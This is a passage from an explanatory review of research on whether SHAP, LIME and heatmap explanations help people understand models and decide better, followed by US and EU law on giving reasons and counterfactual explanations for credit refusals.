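In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal avoided the giveaway problem by hiding the explanations when participants predicted the model's output for new cases. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables, and also asked people to predict how the output would change after an edit to the input. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's behaviour on tables, and an explanation based on similar examples helped them predict the effect of edits. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Hase and Bansal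 suspected that some explanations were poor or that people could not remember all the examples, but, as Rawshan and colleagues note, they tested neither idea.

### When data scientists read the charts

Students and online volunteers may lack the training to read importance scores, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied people who work with machine learning. The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts of an additive model, which people can read directly.

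The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced their age with 38, the average, as a careless programmer might do with missing values. This made the predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump, and one person wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." That participant was using the readable model, so the problem is not limited to SHAP. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

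A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then asked what the axes of the charts meant. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% did so partly. About 23% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand the axis at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct labels. Some people may have copied the title because they were in a hurry, but that does not explain why so many others gave a wrong meaning.

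Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names in the chart shown to about half of the participants, so that the least influential features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others, so the nonsensical chart had little influence on that decision. Few participants in any group voiced suspicions. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy. They had some reason to, because its test accuracy was about 90%, and several cited performance figures or their own experience.

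*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes in more detail the company meeting that Kumar and colleagues cite, where a feature list won people over by matching their intuitions. The team had built models to predict which customers would cancel a service, but only about 30% of the customers flagged by the better model went on to cancel. Two business analysts still called the results useful within minutes of seeing them. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at any customer accounts.

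One analyst asked why a feature the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the company might already be handling it so well that it no longer separated customers who left from those who stayed. That can happen, and the team could have checked older data for signs of it.

### What readers bring to a chart

These studies suggest several reasons why people misread scores. One is that they fill gaps in the chart with what they already believe. A survey participant who saw a chart with rearranged feature names explained that a married, college-educated person with a full-time private-sector job would have a high income, "which makes actual sense". This explanation was plausible, but it came from the participant's own knowledge, because the names on the chart were wrong.

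Another reason is that people trust professional-looking charts. One of the 11 data scientists admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that a popular tool must be showing them for a reason. Another trusted a tool more because it produced charts they had never seen before. Neither a tool's popularity nor the novelty of its charts is evidence about the model.

Readers also mistake the score for some other quantity, as when the student treated the scores for vinegar taint and alcohol as measurements of the wine. When asked what the AI was looking for, 23 participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the line underneath. A reader of the lender's scores could similarly mistake −4 for the applicant's debt or credit score.

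A correct score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the feature is. In *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), 54 people rated how well they understood the features in two datasets. In the medical data, the feature they understood least was "hearing (left)", probably because nobody had explained how the data recorded it. They understood even the blood tests with names like ALT and GTP better. Some explanations were confusing for a technical reason. The software had split each customer's contract type into several yes-or-no features, so one explanation said that a contract was "not One year" instead of giving its type.

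### Is the method, the display or the training to blame?

Some of the difficulty comes from the scores themselves. In a nonlinear model, the −4 for debt doesn't show what would happen if the applicant paid some of it off, even if the score is clearly labeled. Correct highlighting isn't enough either, since many people in the wiggly-line experiment learned little from a perfect heatmap.

The display also matters. In the CoAX study, the signed and unsigned bars came from the same scores, and on the forest data the signed bars raised accuracy by 33 points while participants could see them. This is good evidence that colour and direction help people read a single prediction, but not that they help people learn the model. In the 2020 survey, people read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, with more confidence and less mental effort. The tools differed in both model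 and chart design, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

Developers could also choose features that people understand. Rossberg and colleagues took the ten most predictive features in each dataset and kept the five that people had rated easiest to understand. This lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with using the five most predictive features, and raised the average rating for ease of understanding by 0.30 to 0.36 on a five-point scale. They have not yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better.

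The evidence that training helps is weaker. Every participant in the 2020 survey had access to a tutorial, but few could describe the axis afterwards. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people, a third of those they screened, for failing basic questions about the display after a tutorial. Their results therefore describe people who had already shown they could read the bars. Experience helped somewhat in the 2020 survey, where people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

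A later experiment suggests that ready-made charts can make even practitioners less careful. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Some had charts from SHAP or a readable model, some had interactive tools, and a control group had to write their own code, with a few hints, to produce any such output. People with ready-made charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

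The difference in time is partly due to the design, since writing code takes longer than looking at a chart. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute it to satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model of who survived the Titanic, which predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived. Someone asked what would reverse this prediction might choose raising the age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. That sounds right, but it would not change the prediction for a first-class passenger.

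Interactive tools did not improve accuracy, though Kaur and colleagues had expected them to make people think harder, and people found them more tiring and less usable. Previous experience with machine learning didn't help either, unlike in the 2020 survey. In an exploratory analysis, accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident, more sceptical and less satisfied with the tools. This is a reason not to judge a chart by how comfortable people feel using it, though it doesn't show that doubt made them more accurate.

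## Do people make better decisions when shown the scores?

Understanding a model does not guarantee better decisions. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people's success at predicting a model's output could not be used to tell whether an explanation would help them with a real decision (cited in Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

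### The right comparison

Suppose loan officers decide better with a system that displays a model's prediction and its SHAP scores than they do on their own. The prediction alone could account for the whole improvement. A complete test therefore has three conditions:

- the person alone
- the person with the prediction
- the person with the prediction and the scores.

Many studies leave out one of the comparisons needed to tell whether the scores help. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an early study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model and its SHAP scores than with neither, but the study didn't test them with the model alone.

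*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people's decisions without AI, with an AI's predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change that.

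Agreement with the model is a poor measure of how well people decide. Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants and wrong about 20, and the only options are to approve or refuse.

| Loan officers see | Follow the model when it is right | Follow the model when it is wrong | Agree with the model | Decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 | 70 + 10 = 80 |
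| Prediction and scores | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90 | 75 + 5 = 80 |

The scores make the officers agree with the model more often, but the number of correct decisions stays the same. If $p$ is the model's accuracy, $a$ is how often people follow it when it is right, and $b$ is how often they follow it when it is wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy of the decisions}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so $a$ should be high and $b$ low. Overreliance means that $b$ is high.

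The formula also shows that an explanation can improve accuracy just by being persuasive. If people follow a model 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 8 points when the model is right 90% of the time and doesn't change when the model is right half the time. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become better at spotting the model's errors.

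Reported trust is an even less direct measure of whether people make better decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) separates trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, depending on it in practice. People can feel more confident in a system and still make the same decisions.

### An audit of eight Shapley versions

The 2026 audit *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* collected 3,735 decisions from 37 people on cases from five datasets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw a model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". In the control condition, they saw only the risk score. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", and rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Because every condition included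 the risk score, the audit measures only what the explanations add to a prediction.

The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features, and displayed them all the same way. The table gives odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no change from the control condition, and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher. A ratio of 1 for clarity means the explanation was as clear as the average one.

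| How the version fills in unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Evenly from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From real cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From real cases, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From cases like this one (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
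| From altered copies of the case with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but some may still help. The best one had an odds ratio of 1.19, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with this version could be from about 76% to 87%. But the eight odds ratios fall on both sides of 1, so there is no sign of a general benefit.

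According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight estimates are above 1, but the researchers single out only three versions in the detailed results: averages, conditional, and altered copies. They warn that increased confidence could lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output uncritically. The worry is reasonable, but the audit did not report how often people followed wrong outputs, so it is not direct evidence of overreliance.

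The audit also tested whether automatic measures of quality predict what people think of an explanation. The version that fills in zeros did best on a faithfulness test that removes the most important features first, but people found its explanations the most confusing. Explanations that put most of the importance on a few features were associated with lower confidence across cases, even though developers tend to assume they are easier to read. The version that did this most was also among the confusing ones. A developer who wants to help users therefore can't choose a version by its automatic test results.

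Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Most of the others knew a lot about machine learning but little about the subject of the cases. The professionals' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other participants, but with so few professionals, the audit could easily have missed a real difference.

### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Two earlier experiments used only professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three fraud analysts real online purchases to accept or decline. The retailer's model was uncertain about all of these purchases, and the researchers arranged for half to be fraudulent, so guessing would be right half the time.

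With only the transaction data, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, their accuracy dropped to 51.0%. Adding an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for models built from decision trees) raised it to between 56.5% and 59.7%. The improvement over the score alone was not significant, and the analysts still did worse than with no model.

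Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new transactions and a more realistic setup. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's normal work, and analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. To check whether the content of an explanation mattered, the researchers also showed the analysts some explanations made of random features and others made of irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

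They also changed how they measured success. Plain accuracy treats a missed fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad, and ignores the size of the purchase. The new measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. With the researchers' settings, it works out as

$$\frac{3\times(\text{value of approved frauds})+0.8\times(\text{value of blocked honest purchases})}{4\times(\text{value of all honest purchases})}.$$

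The denominator is 4 because the purchase counts as 1 and future business, worth three times as much, counts as 3. The 0.8 is the sum of a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5 × 1) and a 10% chance of losing the future business (0.1 × 3).

| Information shown | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
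| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but did not significantly reduce lost revenue. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The choice of measure matters, because the analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue. They lost more because they caught only 39% of frauds with LIME, compared with 49% with the score alone.

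The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Yet they did not pass significantly fewer cases to a senior colleague, as more confident analysts would be expected to do. In interviews, they said explanations helped them see where to look, but they wanted more context, such as whether the highlighted features fitted past decisions.

The test was realistic, but it had only three participants, too few to represent fraud analysts in general. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP before the random and irrelevant features. By the end, they may have learned to ignore explanations, which makes the comparison between real and random ones less reliable. Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, was involved in both of these experiments and in the 2026 audit, so the three studies are not fully independent evidence.

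### When the model is wrong

Larger studies help show why explanations so often fail to raise accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that many apparently successful experiments used an AI that was far more accurate than the participants. In one, people could identify fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow this AI would have improved their results, but using the AI alone would have improved them further.

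Bansal and colleagues looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 people online and chose tasks where the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words highlighted by LIME, and for the test questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

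On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as with the loan officers in the example above. On the reviews, participants had good reason to look for the AI's errors, because they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by always following the AI.

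On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw the AI's highlights did about 5 percentage points better when it was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned to be more careful with it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of showing people the model itself. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's coefficients, the equivalent of the 3 and −2 in the lender's formula.

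People who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients were also worse at correcting the model's serious mistakes, which it made on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The extra numbers probably distracted people from noticing that some apartments were unusual. When the researchers added a note saying an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who saw coefficients were also better at correcting mistakes when they had to estimate the price themselves before seeing the model. Coefficients are not the same as SHAP scores, but the finding is relevant to both because a correct and readable account of a model can take attention away from the facts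 of the case.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) write in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that a 2022 meta-analysis led by Max Schemmer found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions beyond what the prediction achieves alone. They add that the results may depend on the task, and cite an experiment on mushroom picking at a public art festival where explanations did help.

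### Turning the scores into prose

If people have trouble reading bar charts, a language model could describe the scores in ordinary sentences. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned each forecast's SHAP scores into a short narrative. In an earlier study by the same group, such narratives had received ratings of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

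The readers were the same two language models, not people, and they made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. The comparisons below test whether adding a narrative helped when the readers already had the SHAP scores.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
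| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The researchers had corrupted the data by making past consumption look low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. The narratives accurately described the resulting SHAP scores and made the forecasts sound sensible. Most of the estimates in the other rows slightly favour the narratives, and the margins of error are wide, so a modest benefit is possible.

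Lukassen and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that the mere presence of a narrative raises confidence. In the second experiment, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different forecast, but the increase with the mismatched narratives was only borderline significant. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the scores did not significantly raise confidence.

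Human readers may react differently, but a related experiment with people suggests a similar conclusion. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction and, in some conditions, a narrative defending it. These narratives explained GPT-4o's own answers, not SHAP scores. They did not significantly change participants' accuracy. People who read neutrally worded narratives followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

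### Heatmaps for circuit boards and X-rays

The strongest positive results come from professionals inspecting images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment at a Siemens factory and another with radiologists in the United States. In both, an AI gave every image a score from 0 to 100, where low scores meant a likely problem. One group of participants saw only this score, while the other also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it.

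At the factory, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. The task copied their normal work, including a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and accuracy on images without one.

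| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Problem images found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps significantly raised balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing anyone down. They helped factory workers rely on the AI appropriately, since the workers followed more of its correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. In a repeat with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so the benefit did not depend on expertise.

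The radiologists improved for a different reason. The published figures imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the formula from earlier gives their plain accuracy:

$$0.9\times 72.4+0.1\times 57.7\approx 70.9\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times 82.1+0.1\times 50.8\approx 79.0\%.$$

The radiologists gained 8.7 points by following the AI's correct outputs more often and lost 0.7 by overruling fewer of its wrong ones. They found the same share of lesions either way, so the benefit came from raising fewer false alarms. That is a real improvement, but the same change in behaviour could have done harm with a less accurate AI.

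Everyone in both experiments worked with the AI, so the results don't show whether people decided better with it than they would have without it. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and telling them might have persuaded them to follow it more. The AI was wrong on only about five images in each experiment, so the figures for how often people overruled it when it was wrong depend on very few images, although every participant judged them.

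### Can people check the evidence?

These results may be mixed because scores help when people can quickly check the evidence the scores highlight. A factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A fraud analyst who learns that the time since the last purchase raised the risk score can check that time, but can't confirm from it that the purchase is fraudulent. Similarly, the loan officer can find the applicant's debt in the file, but can't confirm from the file that the applicant would fail to repay.

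The experiments with professionals on realistic cases fit this idea. The factory workers and radiologists, who looked at images, improved, while the fraud analysts, who worked with tables of data, did not. But the AI's accuracy could also explain this pattern. The factory AI was right on about 97% of the images, so almost anything that made workers follow it would have helped. The fraud analysts mainly saw cases the model was uncertain about, so following it more closely could have helped them little.

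Better evidence would be people overruling more of the AI's mistakes when the highlighted evidence is easy to check. This happened in the factory experiment but not with the X-rays. Lung lesions are often small and easy to miss, so a radiologist who looks at the marked area may still be unsure. Only the factory experiment clearly supports the idea, and its result is based on about five AI mistakes.

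The review experiments suggest that a quick check helps only if it settles whether the AI is right, as it does when a component is visibly missing. A reader can see at a glance that a highlighted phrase is positive, but a review that opens with praise may end with a complaint. If the AI wrongly labels such a review positive, a reader who stops at the highlighted praise will accept the wrong answer.

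It may also matter little whether a heatmap explains the AI. The factory heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, which helps a worker however the AI used that information. This fits the view of Afroogh and colleagues that the field should work more on verifying an AI's outputs and less on explaining them afterwards. The note about unusual apartments similarly drew attention to the case rather than the model.

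None of these experiments varied how easily people could check the evidence while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would use the same AI and the same cases, and change only how much work it takes to check the evidence the scores highlight.

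## Do scores give a rejected applicant a usable reason?

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 5. The applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 6 scores 0 and gets a refusal letter. This person may want the letter to give the reason for the decision, grounds to contest it, and advice on what to change before applying again.

One piece of information rarely provides all three. If the applicant's real debt is 3 and the lender's file is wrong, "debt" is still a true reason, because the formula used the figure in the file. But advice to pay off debt would be useless. The applicant needs to get the file corrected, which would raise the score to 12 − 6 = 6. If the file is right, the applicant needs to know how much less debt or more income would be enough for approval.

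### The American duty to state reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires US lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, explained in a letter to members of Congress that a lender can't just write that someone failed to reach a qualifying score.

Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets out what a refusal notice has to contain:

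- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

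Under these rules, the applicant's notice could give its reasons as just "debt" and "income". The applicant would then know which figures to check, but not what figures would have been good enough. Outside credit, people can get even less. Federal credit-reporting law requires a landlord who rejects a tenant because of a consumer report to name the agency that supplied it, but not to give reasons.

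In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender using complex models can't excuse itself from the duty by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if those reasons don't match the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

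The National Consumer Law Center argues that this mass withdrawal had nothing to do with the merits of the guidance, and that lenders who use AI still owe specific reasons. This seems right, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require accurate reasons and make no exception for models that are hard to understand.

Some states are adding rights that help people contest a decision. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data an AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help the applicant whose debt is really 3 to correct the record.

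### From scores to reason codes

Lenders call the short standard phrases on these notices reason codes. In a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor, and the total determines the lender's decision. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

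In the lender's formula, each unit of income adds 3 points and each unit of debt subtracts 2. Suppose the applicants who only just passed have an average income of 5 and an average debt of 5, so their average score is 15 − 10 = 5.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on debt | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Debt |
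| Applicants who just passed | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Income |

Both methods are lawful, and they give different top reasons for the same refusal. Because the formula is a simple sum, these shortfalls equal the sizes of the applicant's SHAP scores under the two baselines. If the model has only two features, the notice would list both anyway. But if it has 50 features and the notice has room for four reasons, the choice of baseline can affect which reasons the applicant sees.

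It is better to compare a refused applicant with people who just passed than with all applicants. If a selective lender refuses someone who is average on every feature, comparing that person with all applicants shows no shortfall, so it gives the lender no reason to put on the notice.

A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each feature, so the lender needs another way to calculate them. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) promotes Shapley values for this purpose. Zest AI reports that it has tested the accuracy of the resulting reasons, but it also sells the method. In an article for American Banker, the company criticised rival methods that change a model's data for explaining situations that would never happen. The interventional version of SHAP has the same weakness.

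The conditional version mostly avoids this problem, but it can credit a feature the model never uses. A notice naming such a feature would not describe a factor the lender "actually considered or scored". The interventional version is therefore safer for this legal purpose.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. According to Mondaq's summary of a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can itself count as such a decision when another company draws strongly on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract.

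The leading case on what the information must include is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but one that suggested her credit standing was very good. It claimed that trade secrecy protected everything else.

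An Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and CK went back to court to enforce the ruling. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

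On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision. A company must explain its system even if it is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

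According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

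The judgment doesn't mention importance scores. Put into plain words, the applicant's −3 and −4 would show which data the lender used and which counted most against them. But the scores don't directly show how different data would have changed the result, and for complex models the impossibility theorem means a reader often can't work this out from them. The words "actually applied" also create a problem for any explanation that sounds plausible but isn't faithful to the model. CK had received an account that contradicted the assessment used against her, and the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the difference.

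Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a further right to ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view, and have a person review the credit decision. This right applies even when the credit check is only partly automated, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played and the main elements of the decision. It covers systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring. The organisation using the system must give the explanation, even when a person makes the final decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*.

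The date on which Article 86 applies to credit scoring is less certain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation changed the timetable. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for listed systems in fields such as access to essential services. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that only certain duties and kinds of system have new dates. Lawyers could argue for either date, because Article 86 depends on the high-risk list but is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 has a firmer basis for requesting an explanation under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

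### "If your debt had been 3.5"

The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this format for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Ideally, the change is as small as possible. For the lender, this means finding the input $x'$ that solves

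$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 5,$$

where $x$ is the applicant's present data, $f$ is the formula and $d$ is some measure of distance. Many changes would bring the applicant's score to exactly 5:

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income only | 5.67 | 6 | 17 − 12 = 5 |
| Reduce debt only | 4 | 3.5 | 12 − 7 = 5 |
| Change both by 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

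Unlike the words "debt" and "income", each row gives the applicant a target. Each is also easy to verify by running the model again.

However, someone has to choose how to measure distance. In the lender's units, the applicant needs either 1.67 more income or 2.5 less debt, so raising income is the smaller change. But suppose applicants' debts have a standard deviation of 2 and their incomes a standard deviation of 1. Measured in standard deviations, the changes are 1.67 for income and 1.25 for debt, so reducing debt is now the smaller change. The choice of measure affects the advice much as the baseline affects the reason codes. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend often giving people several different counterfactuals.

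A single counterfactual can also leave out a reason. "You would have been approved with a debt of 3.5" is true, but it doesn't mention income, which was the top reason in one of the two lawful rankings. A US lender that sent only this sentence could be omitting a principal reason. A single counterfactual could also hide discrimination. If the formula took points off for being a woman, a rejected woman might be told only that less debt would have been enough, even if she would also have been approved as a man.

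*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. For example, reducing the debt to 3.5 is sufficient for approval but not necessary, because the applicant could raise their income instead.

### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan studied principal reasons and counterfactuals together in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), because both direct the applicant's attention to a few features. They found that the usefulness of both depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

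- *A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.* Nobody can simply set their income to 5.67. The applicant might change jobs, but if the lender also scored time in the current job, the same step would lower another part of the score.
- *The training data show how hard each change is.* The standard deviations above describe how much applicants differ from each other. They don't show whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or to repay debt.
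- *Features matter only for this decision.* Selling a car would reduce the debt, but the applicant may need the car to get to work.
- *The model is stable.* If the applicant reduces the debt to 3.5 and the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 6, the result is another refusal.
- *More of a good change is always better.* Some models reward a feature only up to a point, so an applicant who overshoots the target could lose points.
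- *There are only two outcomes.* A score of exactly 5 might bring an offer at a much higher interest rate than the applicant hoped for.

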